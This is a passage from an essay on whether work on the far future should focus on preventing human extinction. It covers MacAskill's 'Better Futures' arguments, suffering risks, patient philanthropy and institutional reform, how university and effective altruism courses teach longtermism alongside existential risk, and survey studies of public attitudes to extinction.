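These results depend on *F* being low, and *F* depends on what counts as the best future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define this as a future better than 99.99% of the outcomes they think might happen. If that best future were half as valuable, the same expected future would have an *F* of 20% instead of 10%, and the ratio would fall from 36 to 16.

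Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction soon. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, without war or environmental destruction. Anyone who values this utopia at 10% must prefer an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, to the utopia for certain. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious.

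They argue that even a rich and happy society could lose most of its possible value through a moral mistake that few of its members noticed. It might mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy. If value is the product of many such factors, doing fairly well on each is not enough, since a society that scored 60% on each of five factors would achieve only about 8% of what was possible.

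The galaxy example assumes that more happy lives make the future better, which many people reject. Someone who thinks the common-sense utopia is close to ideal, and likely if humanity survives, is in the last row of the table and should put survival first. But some people's moral views are demanding in other ways. A religious person may think that a prosperous future without faith would lose most of what matters.

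A future can score low without being bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that the present world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Success can also be likely when the target is narrow. *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

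### Whether anyone can improve the far future

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument is low tractability, meaning that extra effort might achieve too little. A single company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for settling space or protecting digital minds would probably need international agreement. People may also oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest. New fields take years to develop, so MacAskill and Trammell think this work is more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away. They reply to the objection that AI safety also seemed intractable a decade ago, until early research and new organisations changed this.

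MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival and is 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Neglect and tractability roughly cancel, so these figures imply that work on flourishing does about 100 times as much good as work on survival. Yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". Their caution is sensible because they call the tractability estimate their least certain, but it also means the large ratios in the table should not count for much by themselves.

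Another objection is that the effects of most actions fade over time, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill answers in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that societies may not keep changing as they have in the past, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, store copies of the AI, and use the original to check that later versions had not changed. Rulers might stop ageing and so hold power for longer. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them. A government that could hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

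MacAskill thinks such events could reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third this century, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. But people must also be able to tell which lasting changes are good. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill combines two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over and imposes its values. In the other, values stop changing because competition has selected the fittest. People today might be able to influence a takeover, but if competition leads to the same values wherever it starts, improving values now would achieve little.

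MacAskill also thinks that extinction might change less than longtermists suppose. He gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50%, human extinction leaves the region empty only a quarter of the time, so preventing it is worth about 75% less, provided that the replacements would be as good as humanity. An AI that killed everyone might also build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who calls this a disaster for the far future has to judge that some lasting civilisations are better than others, and work on flourishing requires the same kind of judgement.

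### When a mediocre future counts as an existential catastrophe

Some of this work is also work on existential risk. A longtermist who tries to prevent a permanent dictatorship is still trying to reduce existential risk, but does not put extinction first. Whether work to prevent less extreme futures also counts depends on the definition of existential risk.

MacAskill and Trammell count a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Greaves's threshold is a loss of 90% of the value that people could otherwise expect. On MacAskill's numbers, that expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future, so a future permanently worth less than 0.8% of the best would qualify. On one reading of Convergence Analysis's definition, a catastrophe must destroy 90% of the value of the best feasible future, so any future worth less than 10% of the best would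 qualify.

| Value of the future, as a share of the best feasible one | MacAskill and Trammell | Greaves, 90% threshold | Loss of 90% of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 0.5% | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 5% | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| 50% | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

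On the broadest definition, MacAskill's average surviving future is barely better than an existential catastrophe, and much of the work he recommends would reduce existential risk. Almost none of it would on his own definition. The disagreement in the middle rows is mostly about words, because people could use any of the three definitions and still rank the futures the same way. But a small improvement to an already good future does not count as reducing existential risk on any of the three definitions.

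### Preventing the worst futures

The model of surviving and flourishing assumes *F* is positive, so that survival is good in expectation. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essays model value as a product of factors between zero and one, which leaves out futures worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves note that farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, and that this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A civilisation that spread through space could repeat this mistake on a far larger scale.

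Suffering-focused longtermists want above all to prevent suffering in the long-term future. In his book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), the Danish writer Magnus Vinding argues that reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, should take priority over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, works on "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. One of its concerns is that powerful AI systems might come into conflict and carry out threats to cause suffering.

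The case for prioritizing something other than extinction assumes that the worst futures are worse than an empty one by much more than good futures are better than it. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 99% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of a terrible one, while an empty future is worth 0. If someone thinks the terrible future is as bad as the good one is good, she values it at −1, so certain survival adds about 0.2 and halving the chance of the terrible future adds only 0.008. If she values the terrible future at −99 instead, the good and terrible futures cancel out in expectation, so certain survival adds nothing, but halving the chance of the terrible future adds 0.4. If she values it below −99, she should expect humanity's survival to do more harm than good.

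Forethought reaches a similar result from a different assumption. Many people think a common-sense utopia is almost as good as a future can be, but few think there is a limit to how bad one can be. Humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If suffering filled all of them, the result could be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the utopia is good. Even a 1-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of this would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. But this conclusion relies on a tiny probability of an enormous harm, so anyone who rejects fanaticism about enormous benefits has the same reason to reject it.

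Vinding and the Center on Long-Term Risk do not recommend causing extinction. They stress cooperation with people who have other values, most of whom want humanity to survive. MacAskill also accepts that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do to reduce these risks.

Much of this aim also counts as reducing existential risk, because a future of permanent, widespread misery would destroy humanity's potential. But a civilisation could achieve most of its potential and still contain trillions of suffering beings, which would be an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe. The term "existential risk" also covers both extinction and permanent misery, so a suffering-focused donor who learns that a project reduces existential risk by 1% still needs to know which of the two it makes less likely.

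### Saving resources for later

Trammell, MacAskill's co-author on the supplement, has also argued for patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their money so that they or their successors can give more later. Interest is partly a reward for waiting, because most people prefer to spend sooner. A donor who cares equally about people at all times doesn't share this preference, so she collects the reward without giving up anything she values. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for 200 years. Although the cities spent part of the money after a century, the two funds together held about $7 million by 1990.

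Suppose a donor invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation. After a century, she has about $131 million. If the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2% a year, her fund can then do about 18 times as much good as the $1 million could today. But a government might seize the money, or later trustees might abandon her aims. The expected advantage of waiting falls from 18 times to 11 times if the chance of losing the fund is 0.5% a year, and disappears if the chance is just under 3% a year.

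The case for saving money instead of spending it now to prevent extinction depends on later opportunities being good enough to be worth waiting for. The time of perils hypothesis implies that donors should spend sooner, because money that arrives after the danger has passed, or after humanity has died out, cannot help people survive it. A patient donor could also value survival above everything else and wait because she expects to learn which risks matter most. She would then disagree with other longtermists only about when to spend. Donors can also wait in order to pursue other goals, and MacAskill and Trammell advise many people interested in flourishing to build up skills or money until there are better projects to support.

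### Institutions for future generations

Future people cannot vote, and politicians who face an election in a few years have little reason to spend money on benefits that arrive in fifty. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill propose four changes to make governments consider the long term:

- research institutes and archivists within government that study long-term trends;
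- "posterity impact assessments" of how proposed laws would affect future generations;
- assemblies of citizens who advise on behalf of future people;
- a house of the legislature that represents future generations.

This approach assumes that changing how governments decide can do more good than working on any particular threat. A legislature that took future people seriously would make better decisions about many problems, including ones nobody has noticed yet. This is the kind of broad measure Beckstead had in mind.

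The reforms have to last, or lead to something that does. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but did not appoint a successor when the first term ended in 2006. A reform that improves decisions for fifty years and then ends with no further effects hardly affects a future of a million years. But suppose a reform has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the whole future 1% better. In expectation, it makes the future 0.001% better, which is worth as much as raising an 80% chance of survival by 0.0008 percentage points. For a population of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, that is equivalent to 800 million lives.

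Institutional reform also overlaps with existential risk reduction, because a government that represented future generations would have more reason to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Reform would be an indirect way of reducing existential risk if most of its benefit came from avoiding such disasters. But the benefit might come instead from fairer laws and better use of resources over many centuries, in which case almost none of it would count as reducing existential risk, even under a definition that includes permanent tyranny.

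## How courses came to teach the two together

Several introductory courses teach longtermism one week and existential risk the next, as though the second followed from the first, although longtermists disagree about whether existential risk should be the top priority. These courses come from the effective altruism movement or borrow from its reading lists. Teachers who started from other subjects have covered many of the same dangers with little or no longtermism.

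### Longtermism one week, existential risk the next

In autumn 2021, students at Swarthmore College could join the Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society's *Introductory Fellowship*, an eight-week reading group. In the first two weeks they learned to compare charities by expected value and cost-effectiveness, and in the third they read about animals. Week 4, "What We Owe the Future", introduced longtermism as the answer to critics who had complained that cost-effectiveness estimates mostly count short-run effects and miss whatever follows from them.

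Week 5 was about existential risk. The organisers explained that some effective altruists had made preventing extinction a top priority "as a consequence of the force of longtermist arguments explored last week". But they opened the week with a passage in which Ord also appeals to what people owe past generations, a reason that does not rely on those arguments.

The required reading for week 5 covered engineered pandemics and AI. Nuclear war and climate change appeared only in the optional lists. In week 6 the students read criticisms of effective altruism, including a talk by Greaves on how little anyone knows about the long-run effects of their actions and an essay on "Pascal's mugging", a version of the problem of fanaticism. By then the organisers had already presented existential risk as a consequence of longtermism.

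A reading group for law students at McGill University in Montreal followed a similar order a year later. In McGill's Law x Effective Altruism Group's *Law x Effective Altruism Intro Syllabus* (2022), longtermism is in week 3 and existential risk in week 4, after a week on cost-effectiveness. Before the longtermism session, students considered three imaginary cases:

- They could save 100 people today by burying toxic waste that would kill thousands in 200 years.
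- They could restore the sight of ten blind people, or pay couples to have ten happy children who would otherwise never exist.
- They gave money to a malaria charity that could not use it for five years, so the child it saved had not yet been born when they donated.

The first and third cases test whether the date of a harm or benefit matters, while the second tests whether it is good to create happy people. Someone with a person-affecting view could therefore agree with longtermists about the waste and the delayed donation but still choose the surgery.

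Most of the McGill organisers' questions about existential risk made sense without longtermism. They asked students how they felt about the idea that they and everyone they knew could die in a catastrophe, what they thought of Ord's estimates, and what the best arguments were for worrying less. The far future became relevant when they asked why Ord thinks an existential catastrophe is so much worse than other global catastrophes.

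### University courses

*Effective Altruism in Theory and Practice* (Chow and Mattsson 2024), a course at the National University of Singapore, moved from the global poor to animals and then to future generations. In week 10 Chow asked what people owe to their distant descendants. In week 11 Mattsson explained how economists discount future benefits, applied this to climate change, and then discussed reducing existential risk as another way to improve the long-run future. Both weeks were headed "What about Future Generations?", so the teachers classified existential risk as a problem about future people.

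The table shows what each of the three courses required students to read.

| Course | Readings on longtermism or future generations | Readings on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Swarthmore Effective Altruism Society, 2021 | Week 4: MacAskill's talk *What We Owe the Future*; the introduction and first chapter of *The Precipice*; a personal essay on finding longtermism hard | Week 5: chapter 2 of *The Precipice* and its section on pandemics; a Vox article on AI; policy ideas from 80,000 Hours |
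| McGill's Law x Effective Altruism Group, 2022 | Week 3: an 80,000 Hours article on future generations; Holden Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* | Week 4: chapters 2 and 4 of *The Precipice* |
| Chow and Mattsson, 2024 | Week 10: Max Roser's *The Future is Vast*; *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley | Week 11: a guide to discounting and climate change; 80,000 Hours' case for reducing existential risks |

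The Global Priorities Institute's twelve-week graduate syllabus is a revised version of an eight-week course that MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney taught at Oxford in 2019. It begins with the question of how to do the most good with limited resources, presents longtermism as one prominent answer, and covers arguments for and against it before turning to its practical implications. Students also spend a week on fanaticism and tiny probabilities, which Swarthmore's students met in a five-minute reading. The graduate students have a much better chance of seeing where the longtermist argument might fail, but they still start from longtermism rather than from any particular danger.

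### The Centre for Effective Altruism's programme

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs an introductory programme online and offers the curriculum to local groups. In 2022 its staff revised the curriculum and published it as the fourth edition of their handbook. They devoted roughly half the material to general principles, such as comparing options and seeking the truth, and 30% to longtermism and existential risk, which they counted as a single category. Animal welfare and global health got 10% each, so longtermism and existential risk took up three-fifths of the material on particular causes.

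The Centre's staff wanted the balance to roughly represent the views of people with long experience in the movement. They had the impression that such people would, on average, give more than 60% of the movement's future resources to longtermist causes. They also thought that some subjects needed more explanation than others, since a newcomer can understand bednets faster than the dangers of AI. They worried that participants might "read the room" and conclude that they were supposed to agree, so they added criticisms of each cause and set aside the seventh session for participants to work out their own views.

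The revision also changed the order, so that participants learned about the dangers before the argument for caring about the far future. In the fourth edition, a session called "Our Final Century?" introduced existential risk, and a later session, "What could the future hold? And why care?", covered longtermism.

By 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was using more familiar concerns to advertise the programme to newcomers. Its *Courses on effective altruism* announced a round for July and August, and its *Intro to effective altruism* announced another for November. The first two weeks kept their titles from the Centre's older *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, "The effectiveness mindset" and "Differences in impact". Participants would explore questions such as how to prevent the next pandemic and how climate change compares to other risks. None of the advertised questions mentioned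 future generations, longtermism or existential risk. The advertising is better evidence of how the Centre attracts participants than of what it teaches them, and one of the former participants it featured had gone on to start workshops on longtermism.

### Cambridge's attempt to separate them

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (2022) ran an eight-week introductory course on existential risk early that year. The organisers wanted to teach the subject without explicitly associating it with any particular philosophy. They also thought they might reach different people by not presenting the course as part of effective altruism.

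| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | The main ideas of *The Precipice*, and a first look at Cremer and Kemp's criticism of them |
| 2 | Natural risks, nuclear war and climate change |
| 3 | Engineered pandemics, and how to think about future technology |
| 4 | AI |
| 5 | Dystopias, extreme suffering and unknown risks |
| 6 | Forecasting and decision-making |
| 7 | Different frameworks for existential risk, including longtermism |
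| 8 | Careers and next steps |

Longtermism was therefore one topic near the end of the course, after four weeks on particular dangers. The organisers told students that frameworks for thinking about existential risk need not "go hand-in-hand with longtermism", and that focusing too much on it might cause serious problems. They described longtermism as the idea that very long-run effects should be the dominant moral consideration, which is close to strong longtermism.

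A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that, apart from just under half of week 7, the course was almost entirely effective altruist and longtermist in its content and structure. The commenter asked whether the organisers had meant to give an even-handed introduction or to recruit people. One organiser replied that the organisers had not really tried to create something independent of effective altruism, and had wanted to concentrate on one area that many effective altruists care about. The organiser also agreed that they had relied too much on Ord and Bostrom.

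The commenter was right about the authors, but the outline supports the charge less clearly. A session on how laboratory accidents happen, or on why AI might escape human control, is useful to anyone who wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe. The choice of authors can still influence which dangers students consider important. Another reader complained that the organisers had squeezed climate change, nuclear war and natural risks into one week, had relied on *The Precipice* for climate change when better work existed, and had left out methods such as horizon scanning. By comparison, the organisers noted that Cambridge alone already had two eight-week programmes on AI safety.

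### Courses that begin with the dangers

At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans have taught a course with no session on longtermism. The syllabus for *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2021) has nine sessions:

1. nuclear war;
2. climate change;
3. misinformation and "information chaos";
4. superintelligent AI;
5. inequality and conflict;
6. policy responses;
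7. pandemics;
8. the future of existential threats;
9. how artists imagine disaster.

Ethics appeared by name only in the fifth session, which covered inequality, conflict and "ethical responses". The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty was the guest, and one of the readings called global warming a case of "environmental colonialism". The moral question was how existing countries should share the blame and the costs, and students did not have to consider the value of people who might never be born. For the final session, they made an object from an imagined 2051, a year many of them could expect to live to see.

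Holz and Evans nonetheless assigned the section on AI from Ord's *The Precipice* and two later chapters, on how the risks compare and how to protect humanity. They also assigned a whole book by the astronomer Martin Rees, who joined the class for the session on the future of existential threats.

*Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024) again began with nuclear war. The first reading was the 2023 Doomsday Clock statement, in which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explains how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Holz chaired the board that sets the clock, according to UChicago News. He told the *New Yorker* writer Rivka Galchen that he thought of the course after a series of breakthroughs in his research on black holes and gravitational waves had left him low and wanting to do something that felt relevant. He told Newswise that he and Evans had not come to the class with an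 agenda.

The two traditions partly overlap. Holz also directs the university's Existential Risk Laboratory, which says it deals with risks to human civilisation's long-term prospects. Scientists who worry about nuclear weapons can use that phrase without accepting longtermism, but it shows that the vocabulary has spread beyond effective altruism.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter opened the spring 2025 edition of a similar course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a session called "The present cannot endure". According to the course page, at today's rate of economic growth, humanity would be using every atom in the galaxy in less than 10,000 years. Karnofsky makes almost the same point in *This Can't Go On*, which the law students at McGill read in their longtermism week. At MIT, the sessions that followed covered nuclear war, engineered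 organisms, AI, climate change and how to avoid tyranny. The same point about growth can therefore introduce either longtermism or a list of dangers.

Another edition of the MIT course had a session on "moral circle expansion", the idea that people should care about beings they have tended to ignore. Those beings could include future people, but they could just as well be animals or machines. Swarthmore's organisers gave their week on animals nearly the same title.

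### Why so many courses combine them

Copying is the cause with the clearest evidence. McGill's organisers acknowledged adapting a curriculum by people from 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Legal Priorities Project, and taking other material from the Centre's pack for organisers. The McGill and Swarthmore courses probably had a common source. Their introductions to longtermism match almost word for word, both began the week on existential risk with the same passage from Ord, and both featured the same British parliamentary group in one week and the same Oxford institute in the next.

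The Centre for Effective Altruism publishes its handbook under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone may reuse it. The staff who wrote it said they had made many judgement calls and that other people would have drawn up a different curriculum. A volunteer who copies a reading list also copies its judgement calls, so a few people's decisions about what belongs together can spread to many campuses. The Cambridge organisers offered their materials to groups that wanted to run a similar course, so a different arrangement could spread in the same way.

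Copying doesn't explain why the first authors combined the two ideas. Part of the reason is the order of the expected-value argument, which Swarthmore's and McGill's organisers followed closely. A course that begins with the question of how to do the most good soon turns to comparing charities by their results. Considering results that arrive much later leads to longtermism, and existential risk is the best-known example of what longtermists want to change. Chow and Mattsson reached the same topics by asking whose welfare matters, first for the poor, then for animals, and finally for people not yet born.

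In *Are We Doomed?*, Holz and Evans started from a different question, how the world might end, so they could move from one danger to the next without first deciding how much the far future matters. The Cambridge course also started with danger and left longtermism until week 7. The order of a course therefore seems to depend more on its starting question than on its topic, though a handful of courses is too few to prove this.

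Courses are also more likely to combine the two because they draw on the same small group of authors. Ord's *The Precipice* covers both ideas, so teachers can take a week on each from it. MacAskill named longtermism, helped write two of the texts in these courses, and led the Oxford course that became the Global Priorities Institute's syllabus. Articles from 80,000 Hours appear in both student groups' lists and in Chow and Mattsson's. But Holz and Evans assigned parts of *The Precipice* without teaching longtermism.

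The priorities of the people who wrote the Centre's curriculum also mattered. Its staff said they based the balance of topics partly on what experienced members of the movement would fund, and they counted longtermism and existential risk as one item when they measured those preferences. This documents a reason for giving the two a large share of the course, but it is weaker evidence about why they appear together, since the staff could have split the same 30% between two unrelated sessions.

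The influence of funders is mostly conjecture. Mattsson disclosed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist work, had paid for one of his research projects, and he and Chow discussed its approach to philanthropy throughout their course. Donors also pay for the Centre's programme because they expect many participants to do more good afterwards. These facts show that money connects the courses to the movement, but not that a funder asked anyone to teach longtermism before existential risk. A philosopher with no such funding could have chosen the same readings because they are short, free and easy to find.

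Recruitment is another possible cause, and several courses end with a session on careers. But a recruiter would not necessarily want the two ideas taught together. The Cambridge organisers hoped to reach more people by leaving effective altruism out of the branding, and the Centre's advertisement for 2026 mentions pandemics and climate change instead of the far future.

### Signs of separation since 2023

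Some organisations that shaped these courses have since stopped using longtermism as their main label. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist programmes "Global Catastrophic Risks". The new name describes what the money is meant to prevent without giving a reason to prevent it. It also covers disasters from which humanity would recover. The change of name alone does not show that the funder changed its grants or its reasons for making them.

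In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of advanced AI go well. It thought advanced AI could arrive within a few years. If the danger is that close, readers do not need to care about distant generations to want such a career, so the organisation's advice depends less on longtermism. But a longtermist who expected powerful AI soon would choose the same focus, so the change does not show that the staff have given up longtermism.

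In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. The statement did not mention future generations, so people could sign it whatever they thought of longtermism. It is good evidence that people can campaign against existential risk without making the longtermist argument, though we can't infer much from it about what the signatories believed.

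Some university reading lists did not change after Open Philanthropy renamed its programmes. More than a year later, Chow and Mattsson still introduced existential risk to their students as a way to help future generations.

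## Whether teaching them together is justified

Teachers who present reducing existential risk as a way to help future generations rely on the far future to show students why extinction matters. Psychologists have tested how people's judgements change when a researcher mentions the far future, and survey researchers have measured how much people like the two ideas. Almost all of this work records answers to online questionnaires, often minutes after people read a text or watch a video, so it doesn't measure what anyone learns in a course.

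### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's three outcomes for a questionnaire. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit's middle case was 99%, but the researchers lowered it to make recovery more plausible. Participants who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

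Someone who counts only deaths will choose the first difference. The researchers described anyone who chose the step from 80% to 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They also wrote four other versions of the question:

- The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people.
- It leaves people unable to have children but kills nobody.
- It kills people, and a short text reminds participants that humanity could still have a long future after the lesser catastrophe but not after extinction.
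- It kills people, but if anyone survives, humanity recovers and lives for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression.

The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People whose top cause is existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
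| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| No more children | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most people disagreed with him on the basic version. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the victims and neglect what would happen later. The zebra version supports the explanation about victims, and the reminder supports the one about neglecting the future. The childlessness version also raised the share who agreed with Parfit in Britain, but the rise in the United States was small enough to be due to chance.

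The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order. Among the Oxford students who saw the basic version, a third did this, and if we include them, only 24% of the students who saw that version found extinction uniquely bad.

The jump in the last row doesn't necessarily show support for longtermism, because the wonderful future differs from the basic version in several ways at once. It is long and happy, and humanity is certain to recover. The text about extinction also adds that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Participants could therefore change their answers without caring how many people live in the future. Someone who doubted that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members might change her answer because recovery is now certain. Someone who agrees with Knutzen about unfinished projects might change hers because of the lost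 knowledge.

People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest this could mean that careful thought leads people towards Parfit's answer. But the correlation can't establish that, because people who do well on such tests may differ in many other ways.

### What a short lesson can change

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China how much priority preventing extinction deserves. When asked only about extinction, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and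 law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

This was not because people thought extinction very unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before extinction became the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%.

The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, some participants considered a risk to a city of a million people before considering the same risk to everyone. This reduced the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems.

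In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, which made safety measures worth their cost. About 85% solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told participants to use the method in the rest of the survey. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people who had no lesson. The lesson did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%.

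Several bundled courses also begin with expected value. Their teachers have far longer than 15 minutes to teach it. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the method to extinction, or may already have reasoned roughly this way. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that students who learn the method will reach the longtermist conclusion on their own.

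The experiment closest to a lesson in longtermism is reported in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024). The researchers gave some American participants four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and showed others the first ten minutes of one of his lectures. Participants then rated their agreement with longtermist statements on a scale from 0 to 100.

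The lecture increased agreement in all three studies. The last study had the fairest comparison, because its control group watched a philosophy lecture on another subject. Those who watched MacAskill averaged 71, and the control group averaged 66. A randomly chosen MacAskill viewer would score higher than a randomly chosen control participant only about 56% of the time. The book pages increased agreement in the first study but not clearly in the second, even though participants in the second also wrote a short reflection on them.

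The effects on behaviour were mixed. In the second study, people who had read the pages or watched the lecture promised more of a possible $10 prize to a charity for the long-term future. In the third, participants could earn money for the same charity by doing a dull task with numbers, and both groups volunteered for about the same amount. The researchers point out that people with stronger longtermist beliefs volunteered for more, but such people might have done so without any lecture.

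Syropoulos and colleagues measured everything immediately, and suggest that later studies look for lasting effects and test whole courses. Their measures don't show whether participants became more worried about a pandemic or a nuclear war, or what happened to the views of people who heard the argument and rejected it. The effect on that last group matters most in deciding whether to teach the ideas together.

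Teachers can encourage concern for future generations without longtermist philosophy. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports exercises that increase this concern. In the Akron Legal News, researchers described three online studies with more than 8,700 participants. In one exercise, participants imagined sitting on a government committee responsible for protecting future generations and wrote a speech to the public about its goals.

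### Which name people prefer

In November 2024 the think tank Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies of how people respond to the names and descriptions of causes. In the second, about 2,100 American adults rated names, descriptions, or both together. They liked longtermism least in every format, and liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" much better. The description of longtermism followed MacAskill's weaker definition.

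In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions on a scale from 1 to 7. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. When participants said which subject they would most like to learn about, global catastrophic risk reduction came first and longtermism again came last. This is the most relevant result for choosing a course title.

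But 4.75 is above the middle of the scale, so the average participant mildly liked longtermism and liked preventing disasters more. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future* (2025) also argues that the American public supports institutions for future generations, and that people misjudge the level of support.

Rethink Priorities warns readers not to rely too much on these pilots. The pilots used one description of longtermism, which was abstract and mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away, while the description of catastrophic risk listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Longtermism might do better with a better description. Rethink Priorities also asked forecasters on a prediction market to guess six of the results, and they got four wrong.

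A campaigner who dropped longtermism because of the British ratings might also do badly with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. In Rethink Priorities' first study, however, Americans liked pandemic preparedness just as much when the description mentioned the destruction of humanity.

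Popularity is a poor guide to what belongs in a syllabus. Students may dislike an idea because they have misunderstood it or because they have found a real fault in it, and a teacher has reason to discuss it in either case.

### Arguments for teaching them together

One argument for teaching the two together is their shared history. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill have shaped both literatures, and a student who reads about existential risk without learning about longtermism will miss much of what these writers are arguing about. This is a good reason to mention both in one course, but a weaker reason to present longtermism as the justification for caring about extinction. Many early campaigners against slavery were Quakers, and a history teacher should explain what they believed, but students can see why slavery was wrong without sharing those beliefs. A history centred on Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill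 also tends to leave out nuclear scientists, who have their own tradition of trying to prevent the end of the world.

Longtermism also explains why someone might find extinction uniquely bad, a judgement that would otherwise puzzle many students. In Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study, most people who put existential risk first made this judgement on the basic version, and most of the general public did not. But the study can't show that longtermism led the first group to their priorities. The researchers recruited that group partly through an effective altruism newsletter, so its members may have learned Parfit's answer from the movement after joining it. A course needs to explain the judgement, and longtermism is the best-known explanation, but Frick's and Scheffler's accounts could also explain why someone regards the end of humanity as a special loss.

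A third argument is about honesty. The forecaster Eli Lifland, who compiled the estimates of the cost of saving a present life through different causes, concluded that if future people don't count, existential risk is not clearly a better use of donations than global health. He was suspicious of the claim that people should work on the same problem whether or not they care about future generations. He argued that if organisers care about extinction mainly because of the far future, it is somewhat dishonest to tell recruits only that they might die soon. He thought this mattered most for people who would go on to work on the risks, less for donors, and perhaps less still for policymakers.

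Alexander replied that the comparison was too academic. He argued that people choosing between keeping everyone they love alive and giving chickens bigger cages will not work out the cost per life. But he added that, to the extent he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland thought this was exactly what recruiters should tell people, and pointed out that Alexander's original post had left it out.

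Lifland's argument is sound for anyone who asks students to change their careers, but it does not support teaching longtermism first. He himself suggested introducing the dangers before using the word, making clear that many of them are near, and then explaining that part of the reason for giving them such high priority is the long future humanity could have. Honesty also requires a teacher who presents existential risk as a consequence of longtermism to tell students that many people fear the same dangers for ordinary reasons.

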